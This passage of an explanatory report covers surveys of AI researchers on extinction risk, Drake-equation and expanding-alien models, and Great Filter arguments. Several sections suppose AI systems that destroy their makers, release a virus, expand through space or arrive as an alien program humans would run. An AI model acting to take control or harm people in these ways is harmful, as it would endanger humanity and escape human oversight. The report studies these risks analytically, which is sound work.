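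A much smaller poll of 103 researchers, conducted by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, found similarly mixed views. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-run effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat bad one and 9.7% an extremely bad one. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. The 9.7% is a share of researchers, so it cannot be compared with the 14% in the AI Impacts table, which is an average probability.

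### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts accidentally showed how unreliable such answers can be. In 2023 it asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and others how likely human inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Yet the median answer was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second.

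AI Impacts found something similar in 2024 when it asked researchers about timing. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do every occupation. The researchers gave 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, though the answers should be close because an occupation is made of tasks. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

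Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts presents the danger. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that in 2023 every respondent who finished the survey considered something like extinction in two different ways, and that three of the four versions of the question had a median of 5% and the other had a median of 10%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) mentions that Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2% from a similar question. These results make it unlikely that the 5% came from the odd wording of one question. But all the versions name an extreme outcome and then ask for a percentage, so they could share a bias.

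When a different team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because someone may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation. But it suggests that many respondents form a probability only when asked for one.

#### Very small probabilities

The format in which people answer can affect their estimates more than the wording of the question. Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humans were to go extinct from any cause by 2100. One group was asked for a percentage and gave a median of 5%. Another group was shown examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X". Its median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

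Both formats bias the answers. A percentage scale encourages people to choose whole numbers, and rounding 0.01% up to 1% multiplies it by 100. A list of rare accidents lowers the answers by suggesting that extinction is similarly rare. Experts and superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities than the public, but no one has practice in distinguishing a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction from a 1-in-10,000 chance.

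Another problem with means is that a few high answers can outweigh all the others. If nine people put a risk at 0.1% and one puts it at 50%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 5.1%. The median has the opposite problem, since it would stay at 0.1% even if the tenth person had excellent reasons for answering 50%.

Results also depend on how much damage counts as an AI catastrophe. The 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The 5% chance it gave for the rapid world was of more than 800 million people dying by the same year.

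### Who answers

For its fourth survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 responses. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, or those who found the subject silly may have ignored the email. In 2023, Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but nobody knows the views of those who did not answer.

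The survey probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Employees of these companies know more about unreleased systems than other researchers do, but they also have financial reasons to play down the danger, and those who work on safety may have professional reasons to emphasise it.

A self-selected group can give very different answers from researchers. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap to who came, the altered wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,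 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews with current and former AI company staff in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. The makers of the series found interviewees through their own contacts and admit that the sample is unrepresentative.

The gap between the tournament's experts and superforecasters may have a similar cause. People who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to become specialists in AI risk, so specialists' estimates are high partly because of who chose the field. The specialists could still be right, since the arguments that persuaded them to join may be good.

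### Questions without feedback

People who forecast extinction can't learn from repeated outcomes, as weather forecasters learn from thousands of days of rain and sunshine. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 can be scored only if humanity survives, and then whoever gave the lowest probability will have the best score, whatever the true risk was.

Surviving a century would also be only weak evidence about which forecast was right. The chance of survival is 99.62% if the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38% is correct, and 97% if the experts' estimate of 3% is correct, so survival would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1. It would take about 86 such centuries for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 10 to 1.

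Karger and colleagues tried to get around this by rewarding some participants for predicting what other participants would forecast. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it rewards them for predicting the consensus rather than the truth. In a prediction market, a correct bet on extinction would pay out when nobody was left to spend the money, so a low price could reflect the worthless payout as much as a low risk.

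### Why 2100 is an awkward place to stop

Most of these forecasts end in 2100, a date with no special importance for any of the hazards. In the rapid world, the 2026 panel's medians imply an AI catastrophe risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year from then until 2100, so the experts apparently expected the danger to decline but not disappear. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year after 2100, the total would reach about 19% by 2200.

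Estimates of extinction from other causes also need to look beyond 2100. The 11 sceptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues studied thought AI was hardly a danger before 2100 but gave bad outcomes a 30% chance over a thousand years, so stopping at 2100 would leave out nearly all the danger they saw. If superintelligent AI arrived only in those later centuries, pandemics and wars would have more time to cause extinction first.

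None of the figures above gives a separate probability for alien AI. Survey respondents who took the possibility seriously would have had to include it in "extinction from any cause", and in Ord's table it would fall among the other risks. Estimating the long-run probability of alien AI requires evidence about how often expanding civilisations arise and how fast they travel, which surveys of AI researchers cannot provide.

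## How common alien civilisations are, and when their AI could reach Earth

An alien AI can reach Earth only if a technological civilisation has arisen elsewhere and built machines that spread through space, early enough and close enough for them to get here. Nobody has observed any of this. Estimates of how common such civilisations are draw on what astronomers know about stars and planets, the timing of life on Earth, and the lack of any visible sign of aliens. They range from near certainty that aliens exist to a strong chance that we are alone, but all imply that an arrival in the next thousand years is very unlikely.

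### The Drake equation

The usual starting point is the Drake equation, named after the astronomer Frank Drake. It multiplies seven factors to estimate N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that are currently sending out detectable signals:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

People long tended to estimate the number of civilisations by putting a single guess into each factor, which hides how uncertain the result is. Suppose the galaxy has 100 billion suitable planets, and the chance that a planet produces a civilisation is equally likely to be 1 in a billion or 1 in 10²⁰. The first value implies about 100 civilisations and the second almost certainly none. The average is about 50, but there is about a 50% chance that the galaxy has none.

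Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, replaced the single guesses with whole ranges. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, list them:

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R | Stars that form in the galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
| fp | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
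| fl | Fraction of habitable planets on which life starts | Almost 0 to 1 |
| fi | Fraction of those on which intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | Fraction of those that send detectable signals | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which they send signals | 100 to 10 billion |

For six of the factors, Sandberg and colleagues assumed that every power of ten within the factor's range was equally likely. But they modelled the start of life as a rare chemical event whose rate could vary over tens of orders of magnitude.

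They then drew a random value for each factor, multiplied the values together and repeated this many times. The average number of civilisations in the galaxy was about 27 million, but the median was 0.32. The expected number was below one for the galaxy in 52% of the draws, and below one for the whole observable universe in 38%. Sandberg and colleagues took these percentages as the chances that we are alone in each. Two later attempts to reproduce the calculation, one of them by Baak and Snoek, gave 26% rather than 38% for the observable universe.

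One published criticism is that almost the whole result comes from the factor for the start of life. When the critic based this factor's range on published estimates, as was done for the other factors, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe fell from 26% to 0.004%. The critic preferred a range of 1% to 100%, partly because life appeared soon after the Earth became habitable. With some changes to the other factors, this range gave a 6% chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

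Using a range of 1% to 100% means assuming that life starts fairly easily, which is hard to justify when nobody knows how it started on Earth. Even with the critic's numbers, civilisations could be too far apart for us to have noticed any. That reply to the criticism is weaker if civilisations can travel between galaxies, because an older one should then have had time to reach us.

### Whether our own existence is evidence

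Many of the draws by Sandberg and colleagues imply an observable universe with almost no chance of containing any civilisation at all. Baak and Snoek object that we know it contains at least one. If the expected number is n, and civilisations arise independently, then

chance of at least one civilisation = 1 − e^(−n)

This chance is 5% when n is 0.051, so Baak and Snoek exclude lower values at 95% confidence. The share of draws with an expected number below one then falls from 26% to 2.4% for the observable universe. For the galaxy it falls only from 48% to 32%, so we could easily still be alone in it.

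An expected number above one does not guarantee a second civilisation, so the 97.6% is not the probability that other civilisations exist. Given that at least one civilisation exists, the chance of another is 42% if the expected number is exactly one, and about 2.5% if it is at the lower limit of 0.051.

The result depends on the assumption that our existence counts as evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that it doesn't, because we were bound to find ourselves on a planet with life whether life is common or rare. Baak and Snoek follow Daniel Whitmire, who replies that we should ask how probable the evidence was before we had it. Someone who sees a coin land heads 20 times in a row should suspect that it has two heads, even though the tosses are already over, because a fair coin had only about a one-in-a-million chance of doing that.

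Unlike a coin landing tails, an empty universe would have had nobody to observe it. How much this matters depends on how far the universe extends beyond the part we can observe. If it is vast enough, civilisations will arise somewhere even if the expected number per observable region is only one trillionth, and nearly all of them will be alone in their region. Under SSA, our existence is then no evidence against such a low number, because somebody would exist whether the number was low or high. Under SIA, our existence is strong evidence against it, because the number of observers in our situation is proportional to n.

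Baak and Snoek's formula behaves like SIA when civilisations are rare, because 1 − e^(−n) is close to n when n is small. Someone who rejects SIA, and thinks the universe is much larger than the part we can see, therefore also has good reason to reject the 97.6%.

### Hard steps and the puzzle of our early arrival

The Drake equation does not model how the number of civilisations changes over time, or what happens when one spreads. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) addresses both. It distinguishes "quiet" aliens from "loud" ones, which expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they take. Its model of loud aliens, also called "grabby", starts with the number of difficult steps between dead matter and a civilisation.

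Carter introduced this part of the model, also in 1983. A step is hard if it would take, on average, far longer than a planet stays habitable. If a step takes a years on average, a planet that is habitable for T years has a chance of about T/a of completing it in time. If n hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all is about

Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

A planet's chance of producing a civilisation is proportional to Tⁿ, where T is how long the planet stays habitable and n is the number of hard steps. With six hard steps, a planet that is habitable for 50 billion years is a million times more likely to produce a civilisation than one habitable for 5 billion. Making the steps harder lowers both planets' chances but doesn't change this ratio.

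Researchers have used the same mathematics for cancer since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, and each would usually take much longer than a lifetime to occur in any one cell. About 40% of people still develop cancer, because a body has roughly 30 trillion cells where it could start.

On the few planets that complete all the steps in time, each step takes about the same time on average, however hard it is. This weakens the argument that life must start easily, which rests on its early appearance on Earth. If several hard steps had to follow, life had to start early here for humans to exist.

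The even spacing also lets us estimate the number of steps. The Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, and n hard steps divide it into n + 1 intervals, including the time left at the end. The Earth will stay habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, which implies 3.9 steps if that is a typical interval. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which implies 12.5 by the same reasoning. After considering several corrections, Hanson and colleagues use a power of six as their middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

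This makes our arrival look surprisingly early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last about 2,000 times as long. If planets around these longer-lived stars can support advanced life, most civilisations should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

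One explanation is that small, long-lived stars are poor hosts for life, because their planets may keep one side permanently facing the star, be hit by violent flares and lose their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that most of these problems would hardly matter on ocean worlds, which seem to be common. They propose instead that there is a deadline for civilisations to appear. If expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, no independent civilisation can appear later in the space they hold, so most of those that would otherwise have appeared late never will.

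### A model of expanding civilisations

In the model, expanding civilisations start at random places, and the chance that one has started in a given galaxy-sized region rises as a power of time. Each one spreads in every direction at the same speed until it meets another. To simulate this, Hanson and colleagues scatter possible starting points through space and time, then delete every point that an earlier civilisation would already have reached. The model has three parameters:

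| Parameter | Evidence that fixes it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power of time | Timing of the main steps in the Earth's history | 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Timescale, which determines how soon civilisations appear | Today's date, treated as a typical starting date | Known to within about a factor of two |
| Speed of expansion | No visible alien territory in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

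Hanson and colleagues argue that our date is a fair sample for estimating the second parameter, even though humanity has not started to expand and may never do so, because it has some chance of starting within about ten million years. They compare this to estimating a strange planet's gravity from how high you could jump, which you can do without jumping.

The estimate of speed depends on a selection effect. In the model, aliens control a third to a half of the universe by the time a typical expanding civilisation starts. If they expanded slowly, we would probably see their territory as patches in the sky, usually much wider than the full moon. If they expanded fast, they would arrive soon after their own light, leaving little time for anyone to see them coming.

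Of the civilisations that started a given number of years ago, we could see those within the distance light has travelled since then, but only those within the shorter distance they have travelled themselves could already have reached us. If they travel at half the speed of light, a sphere with the shorter radius has one-eighth of the volume, so seven-eighths of the civilisations we could see would still be on their way. At 90% of the speed of light, only 27% would still be on their way, and the others would have arrived before humans could evolve.

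This argument holds only if we would recognise alien territory. If it looks only slightly different from untouched space, the empty sky is weak evidence about how fast civilisations expand, and astronomers might find faint circular borders if they looked.

#### Distances and meeting times

Hanson and colleagues estimate that expanding civilisations now control 40–50% of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density they use, neighbouring civilisations would be roughly 370 million to 2.5 billion light years apart.

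Humanity's descendants could meet aliens in about 200 million to 2 billion years. The results for two scenarios show how widely the times vary:

| Scenario | 1% chance of meeting within | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 6, half the speed of light | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| Power of 12, three-quarters of the speed of light | 6 million years | 188 million years | 882 million years |

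A higher power makes civilisations meet earlier because more of them start at around the same time, leaving each with less room. Halving the speed halves the average distance between civilisations but does not change the pattern of starting times.

Quiet civilisations would have to vastly outnumber expanding ones for us to have neighbours in our galaxy. At a power of six, we could expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed here only if there were more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for each expanding one. For us to expect one to be active here now, the ratio would have to exceed 10 million, assuming that each quiet civilisation lasts a million years.

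All these results assume the basic picture is right. Real civilisations might expand at different speeds, stop before they meet anyone or die out. The timescale also comes from a single date, our own, and treating that date as typical uses a form of SSA.

### How SSA and SIA change the answer

*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Tristan Cook, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) rebuilds that model and adds steps that a planet has only one chance to pass, delays before life can advance, and uncertainty about when the universe became safe for complex life. It also lets the share of civilisations that expand vary between 1% and 100%.

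Cook then updated on what we know about our own position. Humanity appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, about 4.5 billion years into its planet's habitable period of roughly 5.5 billion years, and it sees no expanding civilisations. He repeated the calculation with three different starting views about how easily civilisations arise. The table shows the resulting chance that there are no expanding aliens in the observable universe:

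| Starting view | SIA | SSA, compared with civilisations that have not expanded | SSA, compared with all observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic about life | Under 0.1% | 64% | 68% |
| Balanced | Under 0.1% | 85% | 89% |
| Pessimistic about life | Under 0.1% | 92% | 95% |

The choice between SSA and SIA matters far more than the choice of starting view. SIA favours universes with many civilisations in our situation, which here means universes nearly as crowded as they can be without making our situation impossible.

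SSA favours universes in which our situation is typical. It could be typical in a crowded universe, because the deadline prevents most later civilisations from appearing. But it would also be typical if planets around long-lived stars could not support advanced life, since few civilisations would then appear later. This second explanation works equally well if expanding aliens are very rare, and Cook's calculation assigns most of the probability to universes where they are.

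One of the million possible universes in Cook's simulation fitted the evidence best under both SIA and the version of SSA that leaves out expanding civilisations. In that universe, about 7,000 expanding civilisations appear in each region the size of the observable universe. They travel at 80% of the speed of light and already control about 22% of space. SSA still makes it more likely that we are alone, because universes with few civilisations had so much of the starting probability.

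### The dispute between Cook and Hanson

Hanson and colleagues use SSA-style reasoning to conclude that expanding aliens exist. Cook applies SSA explicitly and finds that such aliens probably don't exist. He suspects that Hanson and colleagues used two different reference classes. On his reading, they compare the Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long when they count hard steps, but compare humanity with all civilisations, including those on planets that last for trillions of years, when they claim that it is early.

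Cook argues that with the narrower class, humanity is not particularly early. With the wider class, our planet's short habitable lifetime is evidence that there were few hard steps. He considers equal numbers of planets that are habitable for 5 billion years and for 100 billion years. Under the power law, about 1 civilisation in 21 would be on a short-lived planet if there were one hard step, and about 1 in 64 million if there were six. Finding ourselves on a short-lived planet therefore strongly favours one step, unless something prevents civilisations from appearing on the long-lived ones.

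Hanson replies in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that this repeats his own point. Without a deadline, we must assume either that there were few hard steps or that planets do not stay habitable for very long. With a deadline, neither assumption is needed, because expanding civilisations take over the long-lived planets before their extra habitable time can make a difference.

Hanson also objects that Cook's starting assumptions nearly rule out universes with both many hard steps and long-lived habitable planets, so they cannot show whether the two are compatible. Cook's three starting estimates of the number of hard steps have medians of 0, 1 and 3. His median for the longest time that any planet stays habitable is about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 billion years.

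But Cook's results do not depend entirely on those assumptions. When he raised the median for the longest habitable period to 500 billion years, SSA still gave about a 58% chance that we are alone. In another test, he spread the probability evenly over wide ranges and assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years. The chance of being alone was then 59%, or 40% if he allowed that we might have failed to recognise alien territory.

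Hanson is right that a deadline would make many hard steps compatible with long-lived habitable planets, but it isn't necessarily the most likely explanation, because small stars might be bad places for life. Astronomers may be able to test whether they are. Good evidence that planets around small stars can support advanced life would make expanding aliens much more likely under SSA, but under SIA they are nearly certain either way.

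### The chance of an arrival in the next thousand years

Even if aliens are common, they are unlikely to arrive soon. In the universe that best fits Cook's evidence, light from an expanding civilisation has a 50% chance of reaching us within about 1.5 billion years, and about a 1 in 20 million chance of reaching us within the next hundred years.

Visible aliens would also give us a long warning. If a civilisation starts d light years away and expands at a fraction v of the speed of light, then, ignoring the expansion of the universe, the time between the arrival of its first light and the arrival of its machines is

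d × (1/v − 1) years

AI from a civilisation 100 million light years away would arrive 25 million years after the light from its departure if it travelled at 80% of the speed of light, and about a million years after at 99%. At 80%, we would have less than 1,000 years of warning only if it started within 4,000 light years of us, well inside our own galaxy. AI from another galaxy could therefore reach us within the next 1,000 years only if it travels extremely close to the speed of light, or if the aliens' light already reaches us and we have not recognised them.

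Cook mentions a survey of about 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight, but we could have missed a civilisation that used less or deliberately hid. He therefore repeated his calculations, assuming only that we are not already inside alien territory. A reader had asked for the highest reasonable figure, so Cook combined hidden aliens, SIA and the optimistic starting view. This gives a median of about 2.5 in a million for the chance that an expanding civilisation reaches us within 1,000 years.

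Spread evenly over the 1,000 years, this is a chance of 1 in 400 million a year, or about 1 in 5 million by 2100. The lowest upper limit on natural extinction, 1 in 870,000 a year, is about 460 times higher.

Hanson and colleagues' meeting times give a similar result. If a 1% chance of meeting aliens within 6 or 19 million years is spread evenly over that period, the chance per 1,000 years is about 1.7 or 0.5 in a million, respectively. These figures assume that two expanding civilisations meet somewhere between their starting points. If humans stayed on Earth, the aliens would take longer to reach them.

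The two models' agreement is only mildly reassuring, because they share most of their assumptions. A 1% chance that both are badly wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000 would by itself add 10 in a million to the estimate, four times Cook's figure. The risk in the next thousand years is very small, but nobody can estimate it to within a few parts in a million.

Over billions of years, the choice between SSA and SIA matters again. Under SIA, expanding aliens almost certainly exist within the region that a civilisation from Earth could otherwise reach. Under SSA with Cook's balanced starting view, the chance of this is about 15%.

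Many of the civilisations that Baak and Snoek count could never reach Earth. According to Cook, the expansion of the universe limits the region we can still affect to about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe. By symmetry, aliens who set out today could reach us only from a region of about that size.

### Why the aliens would probably be represented by AI

A journey of 100 million light years takes 200 million years at half the speed of light. Machines could shut down for most of the trip, repair themselves and build copies from material they found on arrival. Living travellers would need food, air and protection from radiation throughout, unless machines created them at the destination. Cook's range of speeds draws on Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), who studied self-copying probes that travel at half the speed of light or faster.

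AI could also take control of a civilisation before it begins to expand. Cook thinks humanity will probably hand control of its future to an AI, deliberately or by accident, and presumes that AI will control other expanding civilisations too. An AI that destroyed its makers could still expand, so a species that dies out on its home planet can give rise to an expanding civilisation.

Competition strengthens the argument. If some groups within a civilisation send out machines while others wait until living beings can travel safely, the machines will reach most of the unclaimed galaxies first. This reasoning extrapolates from human technology, since nobody has observed an alien civilisation. But it seems unlikely that a civilisation would spread between galaxies without ever developing advanced AI, which humans are already working on.

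### An alien AI sent as a message

An alien AI might also arrive by radio. Aliens would transmit a program with instructions for building a computer to run it, and rely on whoever received the message to build the computer and run the program. This would count as alien AI even though humans supplied the hardware, because aliens had designed the program. The signal would travel at the speed of light, and its senders would not need to expand into space. It could also come from an automatic beacon that was still transmitting after its makers had died out.

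Cook cites Barnett's 2022 estimate of a 0.1–0.2% chance that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence will directly cause human extinction in the next 1,000 years. Barnett's estimate, which he called "non-robust", is 400 to 800 times Cook's figure for a physical arrival.

An expanding civilisation that we cannot yet see is unlikely to be the sender. Its message could not arrive before its first light, and in Cook's best-fitting universe the chance of such light reaching us within 1,000 years is about 1 in 2 million. For the risk to be as high as Barnett's, the senders' light would have to be reaching us already, so they would be either expanding civilisations that we have failed to recognise or quiet ones. According to Hanson and colleagues, quiet civilisations would have to outnumber expanding ones by more than 1,000 to 1 for us to expect even one active quiet civilisation to be visible,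 however faintly.

The plan would also need human help. Astronomers would have to detect and interpret the message, and somebody would then have to build the computer and run the program. People could stop the process at any of these points, which they could not do with a fleet of probes. But many observatories might receive the signal, and only one group would need to run the program, perhaps hoping to gain advanced technology before its rivals.

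## What the absence of visible aliens implies for human survival

Astronomers have found no sign that any civilisation has spread across space. Researchers use this fact in models of expanding aliens to estimate how far away the aliens are, but it may also be evidence about what happens to civilisations at our stage.

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) argues that if none of the roughly billion trillion stars in the visible universe has produced a civilisation that visibly changed its surroundings, at least one step between dead matter and such a civilisation must be extremely unlikely. Hanson calls the combined obstacle the Great Filter. The steps he lists are a suitable star system, reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, present-day humanity and expansion through space. If the unlikely steps come before present-day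 humanity, we have already passed them, but if they come after, nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage fails to expand, and we should expect to fail too.

Some discoveries of alien life would be bad news for human survival. If microbes had evolved independently on Mars, the steps up to simple cells would have to be easy, and more of the Great Filter, the set of barriers that keeps visible civilisations rare, could lie ahead of us. Radio signals from a civilisation like ours would be worse news, because they would suggest that every step up to our stage is easy.

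The filter could consist of several steps. Hanson counts about nine hard biological steps, plus having the right planet and not destroying ourselves. If each of these 11 steps had a 1% chance of success, only one star in 10²² would produce an expanding civilisation, which is enough to explain why we see no aliens. He thinks most of the filter probably lies in biological evolution. Even if only one civilisation in a million survived our stage, the earlier steps would still have to reduce the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

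### How much the empty sky shows by itself

Suppose the steps before our stage are either easy or hard, the steps after it are either easy or hard, and all four combinations are equally likely. If both sets of steps were easy, we would see civilisations everywhere. We see none, so we can rule that combination out. The later steps are hard in two of the three remaining combinations, so the chance that they are hard rises from 50% to 67%.

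The increase is smaller for someone who already thought the early steps were probably hard. If they gave that a 90% chance, the chance that the later steps are hard rises only from 50% to 53%. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* makes the same point using estimates by Sandberg and colleagues, whose uncertainty about how often life starts covers more than 200 powers of ten. Because the early steps could so easily be the hard ones, an empty sky is only weak evidence of danger ahead.

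### Which catastrophes could be the filter

A catastrophe can explain why we see no aliens only if it happens to almost every advanced civilisation and leaves behind nothing that goes on to expand. A lethal pathogen meets the second condition. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which a million people could each release one, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year. The total risk is then 1 in 1,000 a year. Half of such civilisations die within about 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ lasts 56,000 years.

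However, the pathogen can act as a filter only if it destroys civilisations before they expand. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, 37% of civilisations would last for 1,000 years, and Hanson thinks fast, self-copying space probes may be possible within a few centuries. This risk could therefore be the whole filter only if civilisations take tens of thousands of years to start expanding.

An unfriendly AI that expands cannot be the filter, because we would see it just as we would see its makers if they had expanded. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) argues that this creates a tension between the common beliefs that many civilisations reach our stage and then fail, and that expanding AI is the main danger at our stage. Either few civilisations have reached our stage, or something other than expanding AI usually stops those that do.

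The absence of visible aliens does not prove that AI is safe. The article gives the example of a planet having a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligent AI. We would see no aliens because we were alone, and we would still face a 90% risk from AI. An expanding AI would be visible whether it was friendly or unfriendly, so the empty sky does not help us predict which kind we are more likely to build.

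### Proposals that AI is the filter

AI could still be the filter if it destroyed its makers and then broke down or stayed at home. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?*, argues that AI advances much faster than the ability to live on several planets. A civilisation therefore meets its most dangerous technology while one disaster can still reach everybody. He suggests that civilisations typically send radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, the number sending signals in our galaxy is

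N ≈ 0.01 × L

where L is that lifetime in years, so N is only 1 or 2.

The same formula implies that a new civilisation appears about once a century. At a constant rate, the galaxy would have produced around 100 million of them in 10 billion years. Garrett accepts that machines would be especially well suited to space travel, so his proposal requires the AI to die too. This could happen if AI weapons turned a conflict into a nuclear war that destroyed everything. But in his other example, a superintelligent AI releases a deadly virus, which would leave the AI unharmed. If one in a million of the 100 million civilisations had left behind an AI that expanded, our galaxy would have produced 100 such AIs.

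AI might also have no wish to expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes a proposal by Sergey Popov that civilisations will leave their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI will see little point in expanding for prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that expansion also protects against local disasters and requires few resources. Sending a 10 kg probe at 1% of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, and the probe could cross the galaxy in 10 million years, about 0.1% of the galaxy's age. Popov may be right about some AI systems, but his proposal explains the absence of visible aliens only if it holds for nearly all of them. Instrumental convergence is a reason to doubt that, since more resources would help with most aims.

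Ivliev expects AI to expand quietly, with small probes that leave most stars untouched. He infers that no old civilisation close enough to reach us ever developed the industry to build such probes, since they should already be here. That inference is weak, because we could easily have missed them. Hanson concedes that small colonies in the asteroid belt would be hard to detect. An unfriendly AI might therefore have spread across the galaxy without our noticing, but only if it left almost all the available matter and energy unused.

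Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, suggests a more violent version, in which an AI destroys its makers and then moves through space killing any biological rivals that reveal themselves. Hanson had already objected to similar ideas, arguing that probes sent to kill rivals would do better to colonise the systems they visit, since this would give them more probes and deny resources to competitors. If they did so, we would expect to see the results.

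### Katja Grace's argument for a filter ahead

The case for a late filter is much stronger under SIA, the rule that gives more weight to worlds with more observers in our situation. Katja Grace set out the argument in *SIA doomsday: the filter is ahead* (2010).

Her example has three planets and three stages of life, with humanity at the middle stage. One planet always reaches the last stage, and the filter is at first equally likely to be in any of three places.

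| Where the filter is | Planets that reach stage 1 | Planets that reach stage 2 (ours) | Planets that reach stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between stages 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Weighting the worlds by total population gives odds of 3:5:7. Multiplying these by the share of each population at our stage (1/3, 1/5 and 3/7) gives 1:1:3, so the chance that the filter is ahead of us rises from 33% to 60%.

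The effect is far larger with more planets. Suppose a million planets could produce life, and exactly one will produce an expanding civilisation. Only that one reaches our stage if the filter is early, but all million do if it is late. If the two cases start out equally likely, the odds under SIA become a million to one in favour of the late filter, and our chance of expanding falls from about 50% to about 2 in a million.

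SSA gives a weaker result. In the three-planet example, it raises the probability of a late filter to 45% if the reference class contains all three stages, and leaves it at 33% if the class contains only civilisations at our stage. The Lifeboat Foundation's page *Katja Grace* describes her later thesis, in which she argues that SIA, SSA and a third rule all make the future part of the filter larger than we would otherwise think.

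#### Objections

*SIA won't doom you* objects that filter arguments depend on time, and that we know roughly how old the galaxy is. A late filter that nearly every civilization fails might look different from one that no civilization has had time to pass. This is a fair objection to Grace's simple example, but a model can include the date.

A more basic objection is that SIA may prove too much. In a story by Bostrom, one of two theories of physics implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists to cancel their experiment, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Bostrom meant this to seem absurd, but *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* (Turchin, 2020) applies the same reasoning to panspermia, the spread of life between planets on rocks and comets. If panspermia can carry life between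 stars, one origin of life could seed up to 10 billion planets in a galaxy, so we should expect to live in a galaxy where this has happened. The filter would then probably be ahead of us, unless many aliens are hiding nearby.

SIA might also undermine Grace's conclusion. If surviving civilisations run huge numbers of simulations of people like us, worlds with survivors could contain more observers in our apparent situation than worlds without them. SIA would then favour the idea that we live in a simulation run by a civilisation that got past the filter. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* raises this objection against both Grace's argument and the more detailed model that followed it.

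### Olson and Ord's model

That model comes from Olson and Ord (2022), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*. It has three unknowns. Civilisations at the human stage appear at rate γ, a fraction q of them later expand, and those that expand all travel at speed v, as a fraction of the speed of light. The number of civilisations in our position, at today's date and in empty space, is proportional to

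γ × e^(−γ q v³ s)

The exponential is the fraction of space that expanding civilisations have not yet taken. The constant s depends on when planets form and how the universe expands. If few civilisations expand (low q), many can reach our stage (high γ) without filling space, so worlds like this are the best for observers like us.

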